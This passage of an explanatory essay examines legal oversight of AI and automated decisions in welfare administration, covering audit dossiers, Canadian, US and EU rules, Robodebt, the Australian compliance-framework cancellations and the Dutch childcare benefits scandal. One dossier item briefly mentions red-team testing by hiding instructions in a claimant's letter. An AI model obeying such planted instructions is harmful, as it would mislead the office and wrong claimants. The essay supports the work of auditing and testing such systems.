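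In Britain, the new safeguards don't apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. For these cases, Huq looks to an older rule that an official must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. In *Tameside* (1976), a minister ordered a local council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. He doubted that the council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost the case because he hadn't found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

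Huq argues that this duty extends to the software, so an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. An officer who knew that the agent often misjudged who lives in a household, and signed Maria's refusal without checking, would struggle to show they had met this duty. The duty would also be more demanding for hardship claims, since courts expect better information when an official has wider discretion.

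However, courts largely let the authority decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. They won't intervene just because another phone call would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether such a lenient test is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision, while Huq thinks courts can adapt it. Maria would have to go to court to rely on the duty, whereas if the agent had refused her on its own, she could have asked the city for human intervention under Article 22C.

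## The view that oversight must cover the whole system

A duty that Maria can enforce only by suing won't do much for the other people the agent refused. If the agent misreads "lives with", it will make the same mistake for every tenant who has a relative sleeping on the sofa, and most of them will never complain. A clerk with the same misunderstanding would get only their own claims wrong until a colleague noticed, whereas software can get all the claims wrong for years.

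Some lawyers therefore want the law to examine the system itself, including its design, the tests it passed and how the office monitors it in use. Much of this can happen before the first claim arrives. It also turns up evidence that no single file contains. Nobody could tell from the refusal of Maria's claim alone that the agent turns down carers twice as often as other claimants, or that it began doing so the day the vendor released an update.

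### A file on the machine

Caputo has developed this idea into a proposal for American law. Caputo argues that since the arrival of the railways, government has needed experts to deal with complicated technology, and courts have struggled to judge whether the experts were right. Courts check procedure instead, and procedural requirements have accumulated. A recent revision of the national limit on fine-particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo wants courts to check something more informative than the procedural record, without having to learn machine learning.

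The centrepiece is a "Model and System Dossier". An agency would compile one for each AI system that it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would join the administrative record, the file a court reads when it reviews what the agency did. Caputo lists nine parts, which for Maria's city might cover:

- what the agent is for and how much it decides, including whether the officers who may overrule it ever do
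- what data the vendor trained the model on, what data the agent reads in use, and the known gaps in both
- how often it gets claims like Maria's right, with separate figures for different groups of claimants
- what happened when testers tried to make it fail, for example by hiding instructions in a claimant's letter
- how the office will notice if the agent gets worse, and how much worse it must get before somebody reviews it
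- what anybody can reconstruct about the reasoning in a single case, and how far to trust that reconstruction
- every change to the system, with the reason for it
- which official is responsible, and who may authorise a change
- what the vendor's contract lets the city inspect, and what the vendor keeps secret

A system that sorts the post would need hardly any of this, while one that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a lot. The first item is probably the most useful. Much of the law on automated decisions concerns what power an officer has to disagree with the machine. Caputo also asks how often officers use that power.

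An agent is harder to document than a credit score because its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as well as on the model. Letting it email landlords may matter more than any flaw in the model. An agent also takes more work to test. To see how it handles old claims without sending real emails, the city needs a mock office with a copy of the population register and a simulated landlord that replies.

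### When an update changes the rule

Caputo's trigger for model changes is meant to keep the dossier current without requiring a public consultation on every adjustment. An update would count as material if it significantly changed the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected. A rise in the refusal rate beyond a preset threshold would normally qualify, and a change in reasoning might qualify even if the refusal rate stayed the same. For example, if a disability model switched from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, claimants would need to submit different documents. An update could also be more accurate overall but worse for one group. Replacing the whole architecture might deserve more scrutiny than retraining the existing model.

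After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain what effects it expected. This is less demanding than the public comment process that American agencies use for many new rules. An update that altered the standard itself would still need the full process for amending a rule.

Setting the thresholds is difficult. Suppose the city runs a thousand old claims through both versions of its agent, and the new one refuses 31% where the old one refused 28%. The office that wants the update has an obvious interest in setting the threshold beforehand so that a three-point difference doesn't matter. The overall refusal rate can also hide larger changes, since the new version may have reversed about a hundred decisions in each direction.

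### Deference an agency has to earn

Under the last part of the scheme, which Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would check whether the agency had compiled the dossier, run the tests, kept its logs and obtained independent confirmation that it met the auditing standards, rather than whether its AI had reasoned correctly. If the agency had done all this, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. The court would be more sceptical of an agency that had skipped the work.

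Judges can't assess the quality of an audit, so the scheme needs auditors. Caputo proposes units inside each agency, outside checks by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. The internal units may share the blind spots of the people they check, and the outside bodies would need more technical staff. It is a bad time to ask for more staff, because some federal officials say they can't even spare people to review what their AI produces. Vendors may also resist audits. Caputo would let judges see trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and thinks that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights.

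Caputo acknowledges the irony of answering too much procedure with a nine-part file. The defence is that one audit can serve thousands of decisions and can be partly automated, so auditing costs might grow more slowly than the systems being audited. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if those costs rise in step with complexity. Agents will be a hard test, because an auditor has to examine sequences of actions, and a hundred-step task can go wrong in many more ways than a score can.

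### Duties that governments have already written

Canada has had rules of this kind for its federal departments since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project and its risks, before a system goes into production. The department must publish the results and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The answers place the project on one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry more duties. Outside experts must review projects from level 2 upwards, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

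The directive's scope is its best feature for an office that uses agents. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the assessment by having somebody sign the agent's drafts, whereas GDPR Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions.

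The American equivalent, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, applies to the high-impact uses in the federal inventory. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. On paper, these requirements come close to much of Caputo's dossier. But they apply only if the agency first decides that the AI's output is a "principal basis" for its decision, and a claimant can't easily enforce a budget-office memorandum in court. Caputo wants to put the dossier into administrative law partly so that people can enforce it.

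The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, has argued that people mostly can't do what such rules require. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, update the assessment when it goes out of date and notify the regulator.

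All three articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as benefits until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so they probably don't bind a housing office yet. Once they apply, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can itself become the "provider" under Article 25 and take on the supplier's duties. A city that told an off-the-shelf agent to decide benefit claims might therefore also be responsible for the Article 14 design work.

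### Asking whether the tool is any good

British law has no dossier, but Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty to inquire can serve some of the same purposes. In that case, Lord Diplock said the minister had to ask himself the right question and then inquire far enough to answer it. Huq applies the second requirement to the software as well as to Maria's file, and would require more inquiry the more the officer relies on the agent. The obvious thing for a housing office to find out is how often the agent is wrong about who lives in a flat.

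One officer can't test an agent, but the duty falls on the authority, which can in effect audit the agent once and tell its staff what it found. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether *Tameside* could also be used to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their own systems perform.

The lenient test that courts apply remains a difficulty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that missing information makes a decision unlawful only if it was so important that deciding without it was irrational. Craig doubts that this is enough, and would either make the duty to inquire more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision or have courts review decisions more closely wherever AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that no new standard is necessary, because what an authority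 needs to know depends on how it decides. On Huq's view, if an authority relies substantially on a machine, information about the machine's reliability is so central that ignoring it is irrational.

Huq's reply works well against an authority that asked nothing, but less well against one that asked the vendor, received a brochure claiming 95% accuracy and looked no further. Many judges would hesitate to say that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the brochure, even if the vendor had measured the 95% in another country with different housing rules. Craig's doubt seems right for these cases, which may be the more common ones.

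### "Must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows what can happen when nobody has the job of checking a system against the law. Since 2018 it has penalised unemployed people who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. At its last stage, a person lost their payment for four weeks and had to apply for it again. Officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If they found none, the statute said the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled.

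In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may", and officials now also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. For instance, somebody might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The unchanged software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, and nobody considered whether the penalty was suitable.

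The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them in July 2024. After that pause, another 45 people wrongly lost payments under a neighbouring section. The deeming provision in Australian social security law did not make the cancellations lawful, because no one had exercised the discretion.

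This happened because DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what "may" would mean. The lawyers later said nobody had designed the amendment to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked about the missing "must" and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR answered that it didn't intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

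Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules before each release. The Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the system with the statute. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation didn't support, but assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful. The error had lasted 17 months when outside lawyers advising on another matter noticed it in September 2023. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations.

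This case is harder for Caputo's scheme than it first appears, because the scheme's trigger is a change in the model, and here the model didn't change. The change log would have been blank, and the model might have scored perfectly on an accuracy test based on past cancellations. Canada's duty to reassess a system when its functions or scope change has the same gap, though a scheduled review might have caught the problem. The part of the dossier most likely to reveal it was the first item, on what discretion officials have and whether they use it, if somebody had reread that item after the amendment. An amendment to the law should therefore reopen the dossier, just as a new model does.

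An agent working from instructions written in 2021 would have kept cancelling. One that read the current statute before each decision might have picked up the new word, but the office's practice would then have changed without anyone there deciding how lenient to be.

The same 2022 Act required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for people who deal with the department through its software. More than three years later, the framework didn't exist. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses.

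The consultancy Deloitte eventually audited the software thoroughly, from December 2024 to June 2025, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Deloitte could not vouch for the system's decisions and found that the system's logic did not match the law's intent.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's head, Duggan, then promised to restart each penalty only when satisfied that the decisions and the software complied with the law. Two penalties returned on 26 October 2026, so the department can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend payments when people refuse work. The power used to make the 964 unlawful cancellations should return in early 2027, with a promise of human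 involvement.

In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups objected that the department hadn't shown how it had fixed the problems. They pointed out that there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in the year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. That is an advocate's figure, and it is far higher than the 964 in the Ombudsman's finding. Still, Duggan's promise depends on Duggan's own satisfaction, and Canada's rule that departments must publish their assessments would have given the critics something to check.

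### What an audit does for Maria

Suppose Maria's city has done everything properly, and its dossier shows that the agent decides 97 claims in 100 as a tribunal would. Maria's claim is one of the other three. The audit doesn't give her a hearing or any money, and deference to the audit could make her position worse, because the city can answer her complaint with its test results.

Caputo intends the dossier to add to the ordinary record, so Maria would keep whatever hearing and reasons the law already gives her. The presumption covers only the technical parts of a decision, and shouldn't protect a mistake about where her brother lives. If the dossier records that the agent handles households poorly, she can quote it. Someone who has just lost half her hours is unlikely to read a technical file, but a tenants' group might, and could use it to help hundreds of people.

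A stronger reply is that individual challenges miss most of the harm. If any of the 964 Australians appealed in those first 17 months, their appeals didn't bring the problem to light. No single person's file could have shown that one group was disproportionately affected, either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of the 964 were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service.

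But finding an error doesn't repair it. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or roughly A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the scheme unfair because anyone claiming more had to find old records to prove what the department's mistake had cost them. In October 2026 DEWR began a new round, in which it invites the people most likely to qualify and also considers non-financial losses.

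Courts could leave a similar gap. Caputo suggests that when judges find a system flawed, they should often send the matter back to the agency without cancelling its decisions, because cancelling them all could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many the flaw never affected. That makes sense for people receiving a benefit, but people the system wrongly refused would go unpaid while the agency fixed it. Caputo accepts that a court may have to set the decisions aside if the system has systematically refused eligible people. The law could also require the office to find everyone the error affected and decide their claims again without waiting to be asked. If the office has kept the agent's logs, that search should be much easier than it was with paper files.

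## Robodebt: which missing safeguard mattered

Australia's welfare system had already failed on a much larger scale before it unlawfully cancelled those 964 payments. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, used annual tax records to accuse welfare recipients of under-reporting their earnings, and made them repay benefits. Services Australia lists four official names for successive versions of the programme, which Australians call Robodebt.

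Robodebt's software applied a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator, so the failure was not due to an opaque model. This makes it easier to see which legal safeguards were missing, which ones officials ignored, and which wouldn't have helped.

### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian social security law, people who earn little in a fortnight get more benefit for that fortnight, whatever they earn later in the year. The tax office, however, had only the total that each employer paid someone over a period, and employers could report that period as the whole tax year.

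Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the public inquiry into the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes a procedure that went roughly like this:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had reported to DHS.
2. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
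4. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, DHS assumed it had overpaid them. It added up the overpayments and could add a 10% penalty.
5. DHS then took the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

A hypothetical student lives on a student benefit from July to December and earns nothing. In January the student leaves university and starts a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the student earns A$13,000 that year. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$500 to each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing and truthfully said so.

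Suppose this benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight (the real rules varied by payment and year). The software would calculate an overpayment of A$100 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,300 in total, and the penalty would add A$130, even though the student owes nothing. If the employer had given the correct dates, averaging would have been right in this case, but it would still fail for anyone with irregular shifts.

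Replying honestly could make things worse. In the letter, DHS asked people to confirm the employer's annual figure. The student would probably confirm it, because A$13,000 is correct. DHS did not warn people that the software would then average the figure and use it to raise a debt.

Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors from averaging because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The government could have foreseen the problem, since departments already held data showing that many recipients didn't have steady incomes, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

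### Half a million people

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DHS had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatches a year, but now planned to pursue 866,857 from three tax years. The online system went live in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot.

Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, slightly more than it had hoped to save. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but an income average couldn't show which ones. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide.

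Deanna Amato's case ended the use of averaging as sole proof of a debt. Amato, a council employee, discovered in January 2019 that DHS had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. DHS claimed that she owed A$2,754 in student payments from 2012, but it had been writing to her old address (Carney, 2019). According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), she asked the Federal Court to rule on the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund.

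The government conceded all three shortly before the hearing, according to The Canberra Times' *‘Irrational’: government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The AI Incident Database quotes the court as saying there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched Amato's actual income. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", meaning that the decision-maker had no material that could support it. A week before the orders, staff had received an internal email instructing them to stop raising debts on averages alone.

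Other victims brought a class action in the name of Katherine Prygodicz, whom DHS had twice chased for more than A$14,000. The Federal Court of Australia (2021) approved a settlement that June, and Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". A further settlement in 2025 cost the government A$548.5 million, which by Carney's count brought the total to A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the 2025 settlement, an average of about A$3,800 each. The payments were due before the end of 2026, and in September the government announced a law to exempt them from tax.

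### The lawyers had warned them

DHS had the power to recover real overpayments, but no authority to treat an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. DSS policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

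In February 2015, DHS sent Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, a document reporting DSS's advice that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan and pursue the necessary legal change. But by 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

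The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed so much in eleven days. The proposal still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. To authorise the scheme, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Requiring legal authority is supposed to force that debate before a scheme starts, but it can't if officials tell Cabinet that no new law is needed.

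The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since investigated six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it. It published its findings in March 2026, and its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials who were helping prepare the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its investigation of the scheme in 2017. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because criminal courts can't use key admissions its investigators obtained and the remaining evidence wasn't enough to prove an offence.

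It also made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's reforms to the budget process. The Royal Commission had proposed that every new policy proposal should state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on this should go to Cabinet with the proposal. This deals quite directly with what happened in March 2015, though a department that wants to avoid unfavourable advice could still choose not to ask for it.

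### What the officers used to do

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle it, the officer required the employer to say how much it had paid and when. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* confirms that the new system dropped this manual check.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt, often with payslips up to five years old, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want a former boss to learn they had claimed welfare. Holmes notes that nobody seems to have considered whether this requirement was reasonable.

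The old process protected people because officers obtained evidence of what each person had earned in each fortnight. Without that evidence, a person could still receive a false debt even when a human made the decision. DHS also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when somebody didn't reply.

Officers were also expensive, which had kept the scheme small. With 20,000 reviews a year, DHS could concentrate on the largest discrepancies and the strongest cases. The Royal Commission thought that these reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, so the hundreds of thousands of remaining mismatches were weaker evidence of overpayment. An AI agent would remove that limit on the number of reviews. It could also write to every employer and work out each fortnight's income properly, for far less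 than this would have cost in 2015. Whether it did so would depend on its instructions. If it were instructed to use the average whenever an employer didn't answer, people would be in the same position as under Robodebt.

### A letter without a phone number

DHS's letters didn't explain the calculation. They used phrases such as "You need to tell us", although they weren't formal notices under any legal power to demand information. Staff who had studied "behavioural insights" left out the compliance team's phone number to make people respond online. Officers were likely to tell anyone who still reached them to use the website.

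Of the missing safeguards, the easiest to add was probably one more sentence in the letter. If the letter had said "We have assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year", the student could have seen the mistake at once, and so could a lawyer or a journalist.

A better letter would have done nothing for people who never opened it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. DHS was writing to whatever address it had on file about debts that were years old, and Amato's case shows what could follow. People who understood the calculation would still have needed the payslips. A better letter would have exposed the method sooner, but a department that treats silence as agreement can keep collecting from people who don't reply.

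### Five rulings that changed nothing

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided cases afresh. One of its members was Terry Carney, the law professor whose figures appear above. In March 2017 he ruled that raising a debt by averaging was unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish the decisions.

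DHS neither appealed the rulings nor changed its method. Each ruling bound it only in the case of the person who had challenged the debt, so it could drop that debt and keep pursuing everyone else's. An appeal would have risked a published decision against the whole scheme. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted at the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts weren't legally enforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

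In the Royal Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 from early 2017 onwards, so about four in five came after that point. If DHS had stopped after Carney's first ruling, most of them need not have happened.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* gives the agencies' failure to deal properly with tribunal decisions as one reason Robodebt lasted so long. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments set up systems to spot important rulings and bring them to senior officials. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance social security decisions that raise significant legal points. Publication seems more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the agency that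 lost the case.

### Robodebt and the four views

Treating software as a tool of the office would not have prevented the scheme, because Australian social security law already did so. Even if the law's deeming provision covered these debts, it couldn't make them lawful. Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to show that their software performs better than their staff. That advice would have been more useful, because DHS could hardly have shown this. It hadn't even tested its online screens on the people who would have to use them.

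Reserving discretion for human officials would also have made little difference, because the harm at the centre of Robodebt came from a false finding of fact. How much somebody earned in a fortnight is a question of fact, and a formula then determines the benefit. Germany's section 35a would probably allow a program to do that calculation if a law authorised it.

A right against machine-only decisions would have helped some people. Nobody at DHS seriously considered most of these debts before raising them, so a rule like the GDPR's Article 22 would almost certainly have applied. The student could then have insisted on talking to an official. But if that official had also been told to treat the average as proof, the student might still have ended up with the same debt. Amato didn't know about the decision in her case, so she couldn't have asked for a human to review it.

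Oversight of the whole system fits this case best because the mistake was a single rule that affected everyone in the same way. A lawyer could find it without opening anyone's file, and DSS's lawyers did. But DHS had their finding before the scheme began and proceeded anyway. When the Ombudsman examined the scheme from outside, an official misled it. Caputo's dossier would have been no better than the Cabinet proposal if the same people had written it.

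Publishing the rules would have made concealment harder but might not have stopped the scheme. By the time of the Amato case, according to Carney, legal experts had been explaining for three years why the scheme was legally and mathematically wrong. The people who understood the problem could write advice or articles, or cancel one debt at a time, but none of them could order DHS to stop averaging. DHS gave up only when it was about to defend the method in open court, in a case that a legal aid office had taken on over a debt of A$2,754.

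The safeguard that mattered most was therefore an outside check that had the power to stop the whole scheme and that somebody would actually use. The Federal Court already had most of that power, but it can act only when someone brings a case. Holmes doubted how much any reform could achieve, and the preface to the report warns that preventing another Robodebt will depend on "the will of the government of the day". That is a good reason not to expect too much of audits and dossiers, but it also strengthens the case for a check that a government can't disable when it dislikes the findings.

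### The promised framework

The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation itself. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation. The same recommendation said that where departments automate decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and departments should make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

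Recommendation 17.1 would have made the use of averaging public. Recommendation 17.2 lists technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use as subjects for the auditor, but leaves out whether the system complies with the law, which is an odd omission in a report about Robodebt. It also doesn't mention a power to suspend a system.

In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a comprehensive framework. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 were easy to accept because they only ask it to "consider" reform. A year later, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) opened a consultation, which drew more than 40 submissions. The department's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), described it as "considering the development" of a framework. The framework still didn't exist when Kate Chaney introduced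 her bill in September 2026.

Any department can do some of what the Royal Commission wanted without a new law, such as explaining its automated decisions on its website. But when the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reports. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

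A separate change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that privacy policies will have to describe how automated decisions with significant effects use personal information, in some cases even if a person makes the final decision. The requirement therefore covers more than solely automated decisions, but people won't learn from a general policy how a department calculated the figure in their own letter.

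Carney tests the reforms so far by imagining another flawed automated scheme and asking how people would discover it, challenge it and get it corrected for everyone. He concludes that individuals again have adequate ways to correct their own cases, but that the reforms neglect system-wide harm. He isn't a neutral observer, because he was one of the tribunal members whose rulings DHS ignored. But the Targeted Compliance Framework supports his conclusion, since unlawful cancellations under it continued for a year after the Royal Commission reported.

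## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: harm with officials in charge

Robodebt removed the officers who used to check each case, but in the Netherlands officials still read the files that software marked as suspicious. Parents who disagreed with the result could appeal to a district court and then to a higher one. Even so, the tax office ruined thousands of families over gaps in their paperwork, and the highest court for such cases accepted its method for eight years.

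### A missing €190

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The benefits branch of the tax office pays this allowance in advance and later works out how much each family was entitled to. In 2019 the average family had childcare costs of €6,500 and an allowance of €4,700, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). In that report, the country's highest general administrative court, which is part of the Raad van State (Council of State), examined its own role in the scandal.

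Imagine a mother with those average figures. The tax office selects her file and asks for proof of what she paid her childminder. Her bank statements cover all but €190 of her own €1,800 share. Under the office's "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove every payment had no right to any allowance, so she has to repay the full €4,700. The office often reclaimed allowances for several years, and the total could reach tens of thousands of euros. The €190 gap comes from a real case in which a parent had to repay thousands.

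Parents could normally repay in 24 monthly instalments, after which the office stopped pursuing any remaining debt. It refused this plan to anyone it considered guilty of "intent or gross negligence", so those parents faced forced collection of the whole debt. Some families with a plan were little better off, because the office ignored certain other debts when it calculated what they could afford.

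By early counts, about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, and every recognised victim now receives at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied for redress, and the agency responsible had assessed the applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), parliament's upper house, that victims had received about €40,400 on average and over €1.7 billion in total. These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

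The true number of victims may be much lower. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that these parents can keep the compensation, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. If NRC's sources are right, the early count was roughly correct, and the real victims waited longer because the agency was busy with people who were not victims.

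Many are still waiting for compensation for additional damage. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, wants everyone entitled to it to have an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all cases in which affected families lost custody of their children will not happen for now. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

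### A hundred files a month

From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning risk-classification model to estimate how likely each application was to contain an error. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister. Each month the model scored every application using dozens of indicators, such as the number of children. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to an official. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

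Nationality is somewhat relevant to the allowance, because foreign parents must live in the country lawfully to receive it. But the office could have checked this more directly with an indicator such as a valid residence permit. Using nationality instead could give a Ghanaian mother who was entitled to the allowance a higher score than a Dutch neighbour with the same record. The authority found this discriminatory.

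The minister was fined €2.75 million: €1 million for the model, €1 million for using nationality in searches for organised fraud, and €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The authority also held it against the tax office that its head had falsely told investigators in July 2017 that nationality played no part in choosing which parents to check. The office didn't correct this until April 2019.

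In April 2022 the ministry received a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist of possible fraudsters that included some of the parents, DutchNews (2022) reports. The list covered more than 270,000 people, some of them children, and was often wrong, according to Enforcement Tracker. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that staff were told to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

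The model was discriminatory, but it can't account for most of the harm. It selected a hundred files a month, so even if every file it selected between 2013 and 2019 had led to a wrongful demand, there would have been about 8,400 such demands. Only about 3,100 of those files were selected while the model is known to have used the nationality indicator. The office issued its demands for the years 2005 to 2009 between 2009 and 2014, so some of them predate the model.

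Searches that staff ordered themselves could reach further than the model. In 2014, after a tip about fraud, staff requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for an allowance since the start of 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that this search returned 6,074 people, about as many as the model would have selected in five years. A similar search returned 363 Bulgarians. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, but these searches included them.

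### The officials had nothing to weigh

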